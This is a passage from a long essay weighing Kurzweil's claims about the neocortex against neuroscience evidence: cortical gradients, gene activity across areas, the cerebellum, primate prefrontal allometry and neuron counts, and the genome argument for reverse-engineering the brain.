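This steep gradient bears directly on Kurzweil's claim that the modules that respond to irony are no more sophisticated than the ones that respond to the crossbar of an A. If the irony modules are in prefrontal cortex, their cells probably combine far more inputs. He could answer that this is only a difference in scale, which is consistent with the gradient. *Pyramidal Neurons Are Not Generalizable Building Blocks of Cortical Networks* describes the same back-to-front trend in monkeys but, as its title indicates, draws the opposite conclusion.

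The number of spines is also a poor measure of how advanced an area is. A typical pyramidal cell in macaque primary visual cortex has about 600 spines on its basal branches, while the same kind of cell in the visual cortex of the cane rat, a large African rodent, has about 7,900.

Cortical layers also vary between areas. *The Structural Model* (2019) orders areas by how distinct their layers are. Agranular areas have no visible layer 4, dysgranular areas have a faint one, and eulaminate areas have six clear layers. The layers become more distinct along gradients that start at the older cortex around the rim of the neocortex. In the canonical circuit, signals from the thalamus enter mainly through layer 4, so an area without a layer 4 must receive them some other way.

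Motor cortex, once the standard example of an area with no layer 4, seems to have one that is hard to see. In *Spatially resolved gene regulatory and disease-related vulnerability map of the adult Macaque cortex*, Lei, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found cells in macaque motor cortex with the gene activity of layer 4 cells, apparently in a band between layers 3 and 5. Other teams had found similar cells in mice and people. The difference between motor cortex and areas with an obvious layer 4 therefore seems to be one of degree.

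Primary visual cortex differs in the other direction. In *Proteomic features of gray matter layers and superficial white matter*, Castro-Mendoza, Weaver and colleagues (2024) note that its layer 4 has at least four sublayers in the macaque, while layer 4 of the prefrontal area they studied is more uniform. The border between the first and second visual areas is sharp enough to see in stained tissue at low magnification, which makes it a break by any definition, though this example again comes from visual cortex.

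### Gene activity in adult cortex

Nearly all of a person's cells carry the same genes, but cell types differ in which ones they use. Jorstad and colleagues (2023) measured gene activity in single cell nuclei from eight areas of human cortex. All eight areas contained the same 24 broad classes of cell, as Castro-Mendoza and colleagues report, but in different proportions. The proportions of excitatory neurons differed markedly between sensory areas and association areas, which combine information from many sources. Primary visual cortex was distinct from the other seven areas in its gene activity, its ratio of excitatory to inhibitory neurons, the variety of its layer 4 cells and its specialized inhibitory neurons.

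Sharing 24 broad cell classes is good evidence for a common plan, but cells within a class can still differ. Lei and colleagues compared prefrontal, motor and primary visual cortex in adult macaques. They found 699 genes that were more active in the excitatory neurons of one area than in those of the others, but only 125 such genes in inhibitory neurons. Of the 699 genes, 64% to 74%, depending on the area, were more active in just one cell subtype, and none was more active in every subtype. The areas therefore differ by many separate adjustments to particular subtypes rather than by one change common to all their cells, so someone who had worked out visual cortex would have to find the prefrontal adjustments separately.

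These three areas are far apart, so comparing them cannot distinguish a gradient from a break. *Cortical Cartography* (Nano, Nguyen et al., 2021) reviews studies that sampled the areas between them. In adult mice, excitatory neurons change gradually across the cortex, and neighboring areas overlap. In one exception, a comparison of 160 genes found cell types in layers 5 and 6 of the mouse's medial prefrontal cortex that were absent from its primary visual cortex. This is the closest these studies come to showing that the prefrontal cortex differs in kind, but sampling between the two areas might reveal intermediate cells.

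Nano and colleagues think the main puzzle is how gene activity that mostly varies by degrees produces areas with distinct functions. Mountcastle's answer is that the functions come from the areas' connections. The gene studies are compatible with this answer but do not test it.

### How an area acquires its identity

Two older theories of development correspond roughly to the two sides. According to the protomap hypothesis, which Pasko Rakic proposed in 1988, the stem cells that line the inside of the embryonic brain already carry a map of the future areas. Each stem cell passes its position on the map to the neurons it produces. According to the protocortex hypothesis, which Dennis O'Leary proposed soon afterward, new neurons have no such assignment and become visual or motor after signals from outside the cortex reach them, mainly through fibers from the thalamus. The protocortex hypothesis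 predicts results like those from the ferrets with rewired senses.

Bhaduri, Sandoval-Espinosa and colleagues (2021), in *An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures*, looked for the map of cortical areas in human tissue from the second trimester of pregnancy. They measured gene activity in about 387,000 cells from six areas of the developing neocortex and grouped the cells by that activity into 138 clusters. Of these, 104 contained cells from several areas, so cell type affected the grouping more than location did.

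However, many genes already differed between areas even in the stem cells, and the differences grew more specific as those cells gave rise to neurons. Bhaduri and colleagues linked groups of cells with similar gene activity and found no direct links between prefrontal and primary visual cortex. Each end of the cortex had its own gene program, and the areas between were intermediate. The visual program was clear early, and the prefrontal one emerged later. Few of the genes that marked an area in the fetus still marked it in the adult. Bhaduri and colleagues conclude that the cortex has a "partial early cortical protomap", which later development refines in the way the protocortex hypothesis describes.

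The two ends of the cortex therefore differ before birth, before visual experience could have caused the difference. This is evidence against a neocortex that is blank apart from its inputs, but not evidence that the two ends compute differently, because many of these genes may only guide the growth of connections. According to Nano and colleagues, chemical signals spread across the embryonic cortex in gradients and mark cells' rough positions, and fibers from the thalamus then influence how cells divide, which layers they form and what kind of area they become.

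Powell and colleagues found similar patterns of spontaneous activity in the prefrontal and visual cortex of young ferrets. This is compatible with the human findings, because brain regions can differ in gene expression and still produce similar activity. If the human findings also hold for ferrets, these two regions are an example.

### One algorithm or many

Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *The atoms of neural computation*, asked whether the search for a single canonical circuit was misguided. Thomas Dean, the third author, had defended a single algorithm for the primary areas two years earlier. The three argued that after nearly four decades neuroscientists still had no consensus on what the circuit was or whether it existed, and that there was little evidence that a uniform architecture could produce language or abstract thought. In an accompanying list of questions and answers,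 they named ten computations that the cortex seems to perform, with possible mechanisms for each.

A defender of a common algorithm can try to derive all ten from one procedure. Suppose every patch of cortex builds small models, each of which predicts that certain inputs or other models will be active. Models that make compatible predictions can combine, as when "red" and "kettle" form "red kettle", and models that contradict each other compete. The table compares five of the ten with this proposal.

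| Computation | Mechanism and place that Marcus and colleagues suggest | Answer from a single algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Self-sustaining activity in prefrontal cortex | Active models fade slowly instead of switching off |
| Decision making | Learning from reward, and competition between options, in prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia | The basal ganglia learn which cortical patterns bring reward and strengthen them |
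| Ordering events in time | Chains of activity in language and motor areas, serial memory in prefrontal cortex | Models in every area can include sequences |
| Gain control (adjusting sensitivity) | Dividing a cell's response by the activity around it, in many areas | This is part of the common algorithm |
| Variable binding (tying a value to a placeholder, such as a noun to the role of subject) | Several candidates, including loops between prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia | The model of a word joins the model of its grammatical role |

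Gain control doesn't help either side much. Marcus and colleagues place it in many areas, so it shows that a shared circuit would have to do several things, but not that areas differ. The answer on sequences is reasonable, since vision also has to handle events that unfold over time, such as a splash. The answers on working memory and variable binding only sketch how one algorithm might produce these abilities, and nobody has shown that cortical tissue works that way.

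What decision making shows about whether brain regions differ in kind depends on the role of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep beneath the neocortex. If learning from reward happens there, the neocortex can be more uniform, but only because a different kind of circuit handles that learning.

Under the proposal, areas may still run the algorithm with different settings, such as different densities of particular neurons, and the genome probably specifies a rough wiring diagram between areas. A diagram with a few dozen connections among large regions would be a short addition to the algorithm, but one with millions of connections among thousands of small regions could contain much of what makes the cortex work.

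One of Marcus and colleagues' arguments from 2014 is now out of date. They wrote that deep learning had made little headway in reasoning or in understanding language, but large language models now do both well. Most of these models consist of one type of layer repeated dozens of times, with different learned connection strengths in each, so a uniform architecture can support language, at least in a machine. In his talk, Marcus gives an older example of what simple networks cannot do. A network trained to copy binary numbers, but shown only even ones, which all end in 0, does not learn to copy a final 1. That limit applies to the simple design he tested. Today's language models readily copy sequences they have never seen.

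The biological part of the argument has held up better. Marcus says that evolution typically copies a structure and then modifies the copies, and that the cortex is as diverse as one would then expect, with perhaps 700 or 800 kinds of neurons and hundreds of proteins at a synapse. He proposes that the cortex consists of blocks that can each perform several operations, depending on how their internal parts are set. Similarly, vertebrae in the neck and lower back follow one plan, and a surgeon who knows one knows a lot about the others, but their differences still matter in an operation.

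This view is closer to uniformity than the title of the 2014 article suggests. Marcus allows that there might be a single, very complicated circuit. He rejects the search for a few simple principles that would explain the whole brain, and names Kurzweil as someone searching for them.

The organizers of the one survey aimed at this question wrote to 135 invited speakers from two Society for Neuroscience conferences and received six replies, too few to show what most neuroscientists think. For each of three questions, respondents chose which of two extreme statements was closer to their view. Three of the four who answered the first question thought areas consist of distinct building blocks rather than a few repeated structures. Four of the five who answered the second thought the genome specifies the place, size and general connections of each area but not how it processes information. On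 the third, all six said that even a rough understanding of the neocortex would require studying each area in depth.

Six volunteers cannot represent the field, but their answers illustrate a coherent position that Kurzweil's argument overlooks. Brain areas could start with much the same learning mechanisms, and experience could still make them so different that understanding one would reveal little about another.

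### Outside the neocortex

The cerebellum also has a repeated circuit, and a more regular one. Mossy fibers carry signals from the rest of the nervous system and excite granule cells, the tiny cells that make up nearly all of the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons. Each granule cell takes input from only about four mossy fibers. Its own thin output fiber runs parallel to the surface and crosses the flat, fan-shaped branches of many Purkinje cells. A Purkinje cell receives more than 100,000 of these parallel fibers, along with a single climbing fiber from the brainstem that winds around its branches. In the classic theory, the climbing fiber signals a mistake, and the parallel fibers active at the time lose some of their influence on the Purkinje cell. Purkinje cells inhibit the neurons that carry the cerebellum's output.

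The cerebellar circuit has little in common with the canonical circuit of the neocortex. Neocortical pyramidal cells amplify a signal by exciting one another, while cerebellar granule cells pass signals forward and do not excite each other. Purkinje cells, which carry the cerebellar cortex's output, are inhibitory. Someone who fully understood the neocortical circuit would still have to work out the cerebellar one from the beginning.

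A uniform neocortex would cover only a minority of the brain's neurons, but including the cerebellum partly favors Kurzweil. The cerebral cortex and the cerebellum together hold about 85 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so two repeated circuits might describe almost all of them.

The remaining billion or so neurons are much less uniform. They are in regions such as the thalamus, the basal ganglia, the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, temperature and sleep, and the brainstem, which controls breathing. Bhaduri and colleagues also sampled ten major regions of the developing human brain, including the cerebellum, hypothalamus and midbrain. Of 192 clusters of cells across the whole brain, 115 came mainly from one region or a few related ones. Within the neocortex, by contrast, 104 of 138 clusters spanned several areas. The two analyses used somewhat different criteria, but they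 suggest that brain regions differ much more than cortical areas do. Atlases of the adult mouse and human brain published in 2023 show an especially large variety of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where small groups of cells often have their own chemistry and function.

An emulation would also need the hypothalamus and brainstem, but a model could pass Zanichelli and colleagues' threshold for a whole brain without including any part of either. The brainstem contains most of the neurons that supply the rest of the brain with dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline, which change how whole cortical circuits respond. A model without those neurons could reproduce every cortical connection correctly and still lack the signals that help a person wake up, pay attention and learn from reward.

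## Whether human frontal cortex is an enlarged ape frontal cortex

The second step in Kurzweil's argument is that human frontal cortex is ordinary neocortex in greater quantity, and that the increase led to language, art and science. This is a claim about how the human brain came to differ from an ape's, and how much the regions of one brain differ does not settle it.

Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates*, measured brain scans of 60 people, 29 chimpanzees and 19 macaques. They found that human prefrontal cortex has about 4.5 times the volume of a chimpanzee's, while human primary visual cortex is only 1.9 times as large. Researchers agree that humans have more prefrontal cortex, but disagree about whether any primate with a brain as large as ours would have that much.

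### A larger share can be the expected share

Allometry usually starts from the equation y = a·x^b, where y could be the volume of the prefrontal cortex and x the volume of the rest of the cortex. The exponent b determines how fast the prefrontal cortex grows as the rest of the cortex grows, and the constant a determines how large it is for any given x. The prefrontal share of the cortex stays the same if b is 1 and rises as the cortex gets larger if b is above 1.

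Suppose the scaling exponent b is 1.2 and the rest of the cortex triples. The prefrontal cortex then grows by a factor of 3^1.2, about 3.74, so its ratio to the rest rises by a factor of 3^0.2, about 1.25. A prefrontal cortex that was 17% of the whole cortex would become about 20%, even though the rule relating the parts had not changed.

To test whether humans break the rule, researchers take logarithms, which turns the equation into a straight line, log y = log a + b log x. They fit the line to other primates and extend it to human brain size. Schoenemann, Sheehan and Glotzer (2005), in *Prefrontal white matter volume is disproportionately larger in humans*, did this with 46 MRI scans from 11 species. For gray matter, which holds the cell bodies and most of the synapses, their line has an exponent of 1.118. It predicts about 80 milliliters of prefrontal gray matter for a brain with 460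 milliliters of gray matter outside the prefrontal region. The human average was 77.5 milliliters, 3% less. For white matter, the long fibers underneath, the line predicts about 40 milliliters in the prefrontal region, and the human average was 57, which is 41% more.

The white matter result suggests that scaling alone doesn't explain human prefrontal white matter, but it isn't very firm. It passed a one-sided significance test at P = 0.03, and individual people ranged from 9% to 79% above the line. The largest ape brain in the sample was less than half the size of the average human one, so the line had to be extended far beyond the data to reach humans. When Schoenemann and colleagues assumed, as a worst case, that poorer scans had hidden some of the animals' prefrontal tissue, the excess fell to 29% and P rose to 0.08.

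### The lobe and the part in front

In 2002 Katerina Semendeferi of the University of California at San Diego and her colleagues compared brain scans of 10 people, 15 great apes, four lesser apes and five monkeys. They concluded that human frontal cortex as a whole is as large as expected for a primate brain of human size. According to Scientific American's *Brain Study Casts Doubt on Theory of How Human Intelligence Evolved*, the team did not think this made the frontal cortex unimportant, since some areas could have grown at the expense of others, or the connections among them could have become richer, without changing its total size.

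Barton and Venditti (2013), in *Human frontal lobes are not relatively large*, reached a similar result from five data sets, using methods that allow for how closely the species are related. The human frontal lobes, and the specific frontal regions they could check, were as large as expected from the size of other brain structures. They also estimated how fast relative frontal size had changed along each branch of the evolutionary tree. The rate on the human branch was unremarkable, and frontal size had changed significantly faster on some other branches. They thought the reported excess of white matter was a mistake.

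They argue for scaling partly because unscaled comparisons give implausible results. Scientific American's *Gorillas Agree* recounts that sea lions have more frontal cortex than baboons do, and llamas have more than macaques. If unscaled size measured ability, llamas would have more of whatever frontal cortex provides than these monkeys do. This is a good argument against comparing raw volumes, but a weaker one against Herculano-Houzel's comparisons of neuron numbers, because the same volume of brain tissue holds very different numbers of neurons in different groups of mammals.

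Jeroen Smaers, an anthropologist at Stony Brook University, objected that recent studies already agreed that the frontal lobe as a whole was no larger than expected, but that some aspects of it were. Barton and Venditti (2013), in *Reply to Smaers*, answered that one of those studies had clearly claimed otherwise about the whole lobe and that Smaers's own earlier work was ambiguous.

Passingham, Smaers and Sherwood (2017), in *Evolutionary Specializations of the Human Prefrontal Cortex*, proposed a way to reconcile the findings. The lobes have similar proportions in humans and great apes, but association cortex takes up more of each lobe in humans, and their allometric analyses suggested that this difference is greatest in prefrontal cortex. The frontal lobe can therefore be the expected size even if its prefrontal part has grown more than the motor areas behind it.

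### Where the prefrontal cortex ends

That proposal makes the result depend on a border that anatomists draw in different places. Levy (2023), in *The prefrontal cortex*, explains why no single criterion works. Defining the prefrontal cortex as the frontal cortex with a well-developed layer 4 excludes some areas on the underside and inner face of the lobe, while defining it as whatever receives fibers from a particular part of the thalamus includes pieces of the premotor, parietal and temporal cortex.

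Schoenemann and colleagues used a simple landmark, counting as prefrontal everything in front of the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibers that joins the hemispheres. Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, used the same landmark to count cells. Donahue's team drew two borders based on the cell structure and function of each area, then compared them with the landmark. The anatomist Korbinian Brodmann had made the first comparison of prefrontal cortex across species early in the twentieth century, using cell layers alone.

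| Prefrontal share of the cortex | Human | Chimpanzee | Macaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface, Brodmann's border | 29% | 17% | 11.5% |
| Gray matter, wide border (Donahue and colleagues) | 26% | not measured | 14% |
| Gray matter, narrow border (Donahue and colleagues) | 21% | 17% | 13% |
| Gray matter, landmark (Donahue and colleagues) | 15% | 14% | 10% |
| Gray matter, landmark (Schoenemann and colleagues) | 14.4% | 14.1% | 8.8% |
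| White matter, landmark (Donahue and colleagues) | 12% | 7% | 5% |

Prefrontal cortex makes up a larger share of cortical gray matter in humans than in other primates, up to 1.9 times the share in macaques and 1.2 times the share in chimpanzees. The macaque comparison uses a wide border for prefrontal cortex, which includes areas without a clear layer 4 if they seem to serve thought more than movement. Donahue and colleagues acknowledge that drawing this border involved subjective judgments. They had too little functional data to draw it in chimpanzees.

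Critics say the landmark underestimates human prefrontal cortex because the region extends farther back in humans. Donahue's volumes support them, though only modestly with the narrow border. With that border, the landmark excludes 26% of prefrontal gray matter in humans, 20% in chimpanzees and 24% in macaques. With the wide border, it excludes 41% in humans and 30% in macaques.

None of these shares shows that humans depart from the primate pattern. Barton and Montgomery (2019), in *Proportional versus relative size as metrics in human brain evolution*, point out that nobody had denied that the human share is larger, and that brain size predicts this share even among other species. Signals have farther to travel in a larger brain, so more white matter and larger cells may only keep distant areas communicating at the same speed, without giving the prefrontal cortex more influence. Donahue's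 team had already said that three species were too few to test whether humans are exceptional.

### What to compare it with

Three species are still enough to show how much the answer depends on the measure used. The table below is based on Donahue's average volumes, with a straight line drawn through macaques and chimpanzees on a logarithmic plot and extended to humans.

| Prefrontal tissue | Yardstick | Predicted for humans | Measured |
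|---|---|---|---|
| Gray matter, narrow border | All cortical gray matter | about 120 cm³ | 105 cm³ |
| Gray matter, narrow border | Gray matter of primary visual cortex | about 82 cm³ | 105 cm³ |
| White matter, landmark | All white matter under the cortex | about 41 cm³ | 52 cm³ |

Two points cannot establish a trend across primates, and small errors in the macaque volumes would change the predictions. Still, the same human brains have either less or more prefrontal gray matter than predicted, depending on the standard of comparison. White matter exceeds the prediction, as Schoenemann also found.

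The likely reason, according to the review *A Brain for Speech*, is that prefrontal cortex has grown across primates together with the association areas of the parietal and temporal lobes, while sensory and motor areas have changed less. Comparing prefrontal cortex with the whole cortex therefore means partly comparing it with other areas that grew for the same reason. Comparing it with visual cortex has the opposite drawback, because most areas would look enlarged beside it. Schoenemann and colleagues cite an estimate that human primary visual cortex is only about 60% as large as expected for a primate brain of our size.

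Smaers, Gómez-Robles and colleagues (2017), in *Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex in Great Apes and Humans*, defend the narrower comparisons. They think prefrontal cortex should be compared with the areas it works with, because information enters through the primary sensory areas, association areas combine it, and prefrontal cortex controls what happens to the result. They used two data sets, including Brodmann's, which defines the border of prefrontal cortex by cell structure.

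Barton and Venditti think one line describes all primates. The main result of Smaers and colleagues is that the data fit better with an exponent of 1 and separate lines for humans, great apes and other primates, each with its own constant a in the allometric equation. A single steep line would mean that human prefrontal cortex came from the ordinary primate growth rule applied to a bigger brain, whereas separate lines would mean that the rule changed. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because great apes and humans have the largest brains of any primates, so a few upward jumps can look like one steep line, and vice versa.

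The dates they infer also depend on which region they compare prefrontal cortex with. Relative to visual cortex, it had already expanded in the ancestors of great apes, 19 to 15 million years ago, but relative to other association areas, it expanded only on the human branch. When they compared it with the rest of the cortex, the result for gray matter just missed significance in the larger data set (P = 0.061) but was significant in Brodmann's (P = 0.007).

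Cut-offs for statistical significance can mislead when there are so few species. *What's the fuss over human frontal lobe evolution?* (2013) raises the possibility that they hide differences that matter biologically. In Schoenemann's sample, people had about 21 milliliters more prefrontal tissue (gray and white matter combined) than the regression line predicted. That excess was not statistically significant, but it equals two thirds of the volume of an average chimpanzee's prefrontal region.

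In *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network*, Amano, Tanabe and Ogihara (2025) divided the brains of 10 people, 10 chimpanzees and 10 Japanese macaques into 39 matching regions. They warped every scan onto a single average brain, so that each point in one species had a counterpart in the others. By their volume measurements, the upper, middle and lower frontal regions in front of the motor strip make up 11.3% of the human brain, 7.9% of the chimpanzee's and 6.0% of the macaque's.

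Those frontal regions are 5.1 times as large in people as in chimpanzees, while the whole brain is 3.5 times as large. But the middle temporal region, which helps process the meaning of words, is 5.7 times as large. The orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobe, is only about three times as large, so it takes up a smaller share of the brain in humans. Part of that contrast arises because Amano and colleagues assigned the front of the chimpanzee's inferior frontal gyrus to the orbitofrontal region. They also scaled everything to total brain volume without fitting an allometric line, so Barton and Montgomery's objection applies to them too.

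On balance, human association cortex has expanded more than sensory and motor cortex, in the temporal and parietal lobes as well as the frontal. It is still unclear whether humans have more prefrontal gray matter than the primate trend predicts. The evidence that they have more prefrontal white matter than predicted is somewhat better.

### Counting neurons instead of volume

Kurzweil's argument is about the number of modules, and volume is a poor measure of that number if neurons are sparser in one brain than in another. Gabi and colleagues, from Herculano-Houzel's group, cut one hemisphere from each of eight primate species into slices two millimeters thick and counted the cells. The region in front of the corpus callosum held about 8% of the cortex's neurons in both humans and the other primates. The volumes of gray and white matter also matched what the group expected from the cell counts.

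Donahue and colleagues compare these counts with the volumes from the same brains. The prefrontal region had 10% of the gray matter in humans and an average of 7.6% in two macaque species. It had 8% of the neurons in humans and 7.35% in the macaques. The prefrontal share of gray matter thus expanded considerably more in humans than the share of neurons did. In people, neurons are sparsest at the very front of the brain, whereas in macaques they are dense near both the front and the back.

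The number of neurons in prefrontal cortex also depends on where its border is drawn. If it holds 8% of the cortex's 16 billion neurons, it has about 1.3 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, cites a count that puts 34% of cortical neurons in the frontal lobe and 85% of those in prefrontal cortex, or about 4.6 billion, but that count includes the premotor areas in prefrontal cortex. Without ape counts that use the same border, we can't tell from the larger number whether the human share rose.

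If the 8% figure is right, the rest of the cortex gained eleven to twelve neurons over human evolution for every one the prefrontal region gained. This fits Kurzweil's claim that the human brain is more of the same, but not the importance he gives to the forehead. Gabi and colleagues conclude that the most distinctive feature of human prefrontal cortex is its absolute number of neurons, which fits his view better.

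### Changes in cells, wiring and development

If the tissue grew more than the number of neurons did, something else must fill the extra space. Levy attributes most of it to neuropil, the mesh of branches and fibers between cell bodies, and to a higher density of some glial cells, which support neurons. Smaers and colleagues cite findings that human prefrontal neurons have more complex branches and more densely packed spines than those of other primates, and that some human prefrontal regions have more neuropil than their great ape counterparts. Each neuron can therefore combine more inputs. This is a difference in degree, like the gradient from the back to the front of a single brain, but it is an increase in the size of the units, whereas Kurzweil describes an increase in their number.

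The case for new kinds of cells is weaker. Levy reports von Economo neurons, large spindle-shaped cells in a few frontal areas and the insula, in great apes and rhesus monkeys as well as humans, and other researchers have found them in whales, elephants and manatees. Smaers and colleagues mention evidence that human neurons may form and migrate differently during development, which could change the mix of cell types without creating a new one. The local circuit can certainly differ between related species. *Spatial organization of neurons* (Semendeferi, 2011) reports several specializations in layer 4 in apes and humans.

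Brodmann found no counterparts in other primates for three of his human frontal areas, one of which is part of Broca's area. Later anatomists have matched these areas with areas in monkeys. But Levy says the outer part of the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, has no true equivalent in the rhesus monkey. Smaers and colleagues think early primates, rather than humans, may have gained new frontal areas.

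Wiring is a stronger candidate, although nobody has yet explained the extra white matter. It could contain more fibers arriving from elsewhere, more fibers running between prefrontal areas, thicker fibers or fibers with more branches. Ribeiro's group found thin fibers there, which is some evidence against thicker fibers, but settling the question would require a comparison with apes. Brain scans have also shown two networks linking the human frontal and parietal lobes that researchers did not find in macaques. Chimpanzees might have these networks too, in which case the networks would be older than our species.

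Smaers and colleagues suggest that growth alone could change the brain's wiring through a process called connectional invasion. An enlarged area sends fibers to targets it does not reach in other species, or sends more fibers to its usual targets, and these fibers can displace those from elsewhere. A brain that had only grown could then route information differently. If this happened in human evolution, Kurzweil would be right that quantity came first, but an engineer who copied only the modules would miss the most important effect of that growth.

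The clearest difference in gene activity is in its timing. Smaers and colleagues cite a study in which the activity of genes involved in synapses peaked a few months after birth in chimpanzees and macaques, and at about five years in humans. Myelin, the fatty coating that speeds up signals, finishes forming around cortical fibers at sexual maturity in chimpanzees and macaques, but keeps forming well into the twenties in humans. Smaers and colleagues also cite work showing that developmental patterns of gene activity evolved faster in human prefrontal cortex than in chimpanzees, macaques or human regions outside the cortex.

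A longer period of development could produce a very different adult brain without any new circuits. The human prefrontal cortex is still forming when a child is learning to talk, and experience has years longer to shape it than in apes. Kurzweil could accept this, since he holds that experience organizes the modules, but then a slow upbringing would be part of what distinguishes humans from apes.

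### Whether more neurons were enough

Herculano-Houzel argues that the absolute number of neurons is what makes human cognition remarkable. This is the best scientific version of Kurzweil's second step. Her view doesn't require an exceptional frontal lobe, and it is compatible with Barton and Venditti's results, since a brain that follows the primate rule can still contain more neurons than any other primate's.

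Levy gives this view some psychological support. Rhesus monkeys can hold a location in mind and stop themselves from making a habitual response, and people use these same operations in planning. In one task, a monkey must empty the three wells that contain food, out of nine, without returning to any of them, with ten-second delays between choices. The monkeys learned it, but needed more than three months of daily training to succeed in 90% of trials. Chimpanzees can keep about two items in mind and adult humans about seven. Enlarging this capacity alone could turn an ape's ability to plan into a human's, because many problems that can't be solved with only two items in mind become manageable with seven.

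The same comparison suggests that neuron count alone doesn't explain the difference in working memory. Levy notes that a chimpanzee's working memory span is no greater than a five-year-old child's. The child already has nearly all the cortical neurons it will ever have, so the increase between age five and adulthood must come from something else, such as maturing connections and practice. A five-year-old also speaks in full sentences, which no chimpanzee does, so language doesn't require an adult's working memory.

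Donahue and colleagues object more directly that neuron count is not a simple measure of how much processing a region can do, because pyramidal cells are larger and spinier in some areas and species than in others. Amano and colleagues assume that a larger region has more neurons and connections, and therefore more computing capacity. Gabi's counts show that a region's size can be only loosely related to its number of neurons, at least in prefrontal cortex.

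Schoenemann and colleagues doubt that anyone can decide in advance which measure matters. They recommend checking which measure best predicts how species differ in a particular behavior. Volume does seem to matter within our species. They cite a link between prefrontal size and performance on the Stroop test, in which a person must name the color of the ink when the word spells a different color. But this is a difference in how well people do something they can all do.

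Their own data show that the quantity can vary widely without a leap in ability. Among 12 healthy volunteers, the prefrontal region ranged from 102 to 156 milliliters, and its gray matter from 53 to 99. The largest in any of the six chimpanzees was 44. The data are consistent with a threshold for language that every person exceeds and no chimpanzee reaches, but that threshold could lie anywhere in the wide gap between the species, and a change in wiring in the same lineage would fit the data just as well. The man who lives with only one hemisphere is harder to reconcile with a threshold.

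Humans differ from chimpanzees in the number of neurons, in the branches and fibers of those neurons, in how long the brain takes to mature and in how much each generation learns from the last. Because humans are only one species and all these differences occur together, comparing living species can't isolate the effect of any one difference. Barton and Venditti conclude that researchers should look less at the frontal lobes alone and more at networks spread across the brain.

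Those networks extend beyond the neocortex. In *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019), Miller, Barton and Nunn found that the human neocortex is not exceptionally large relative to other brain structures, but that apes as a group gained a relatively larger cerebellum. This fits Amano's volume data, in which the rear part of the cerebellum makes up about 7.5% of the brain in both humans and chimpanzees, and 3% in macaques. Smaers and colleagues add that the prefrontal cortex and the parts of the cerebellum connected to it evolved together. Kurzweil's recognizers in the cloud would add only neocortex, whereas ape brains also gained cerebellum.

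The timing does not clearly support quantity as the explanation either. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old, but brains in the human lineage began to expand only 2 to 2.5 million years ago. *Gorillas Agree* cites archaeologists who think modern behavior, including long-distance trade and finer tools, developed gradually in Africa starting 250,000 to 300,000 years ago. Passingham and colleagues date the prefrontal enlargement to the last 200,000 years. If both dates were right, some of this behavior would be older than the extra prefrontal cortex. Brains do not fossilize, though, and a skull shows a brain's size and rough outline but not where its prefrontal cortex ended.

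## Whether a repeated circuit makes the brain quick to reverse-engineer

Kurzweil's third step is that whoever learns how the recognizers work knows the method the whole neocortex uses. Even if the neocortex repeats one circuit, this step holds only if people can work out the circuit within a few decades and if knowing it is enough to build a working brain. Kurzweil's main reason for thinking the circuit is simple enough comes from genetics.

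### The genome argument

Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010) reports Kurzweil's estimate of how much code it would take to simulate the brain. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, which take up roughly 800 million bytes at two bits each. Much of the genome is repetitive, and Kurzweil says it can be compressed to about 50 million bytes without losing information. He assigns half of that to the brain, and those 25 million bytes equal about a million lines of code at 25 bytes a line. Terry Sejnowski, who heads a computational neuroscience laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed that a million lines might be enough.

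In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, an earlier reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil estimated that the useful information in the genome compresses to 23 million bytes. Kurzweil (2007) gave 50 to 100 million. The difference hardly matters, because even the uncompressed genome's 800 million bytes are too few to list every connection in the brain. Kurzweil compares the genome to the formula for the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed image that a computer draws by repeating one short calculation.

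His biological example is the cerebellum. On his account, the genome uses a few tens of thousands of bytes to describe a module with four types of neurons and specify ten billion copies of it, with some random variation. He considered the cerebellum already reverse-engineered because a simulation of it had performed much like a real cerebellum in tests of skill learning.

Kurzweil's genome argument, like the similar one from Granier and colleagues, supports the idea that wiring follows rules, but not that the brain repeats a single circuit. His 25 million bytes could hold a million of Granier's 200-bit connection tables. In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil used the argument without assuming uniformity, and expected reverse engineering to involve hundreds of brain regions, each with different methods.

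### Genes and development

PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, rejects the premise that the genome contains the brain's design. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, he argues that the genome contains recipes for proteins, along with regulatory DNA that makes cells respond to their surroundings. He calls the genome the data and development the program. A brain develops as billions of cells affect one another, and the outcome depends on the environment and each cell's history.

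Myers gives the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that would take about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's accounting. RHEB activates one protein complex, has the opposite effect on another, and helps control how cells multiply. Biologists learned this from experiments, because the sequence alone does not reveal it. AI systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now predict how most proteins fold from their sequences, which Myers had said nobody could do. But a protein's shape reveals only part of what it does in a growing brain, so his main objection stands.

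Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome. He had cited the genome as a limit on the complexity of the brain's design, in reply to people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He also corrected the date, saying he expected scientists to understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) points out that both men therefore agree that nobody can reverse-engineer a brain from its genome. It adds that "basic functions" is vague enough for Kurzweil to declare victory at any point.

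Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, also objected to the limit, arguing that if a process adds information as it runs, the size of its starting instructions does not cap the complexity of the result. Counting the transistors in an Intel chip does not show how large the programs people run on it are, and building a perfect emulator of the chip does not produce the video game Halo.

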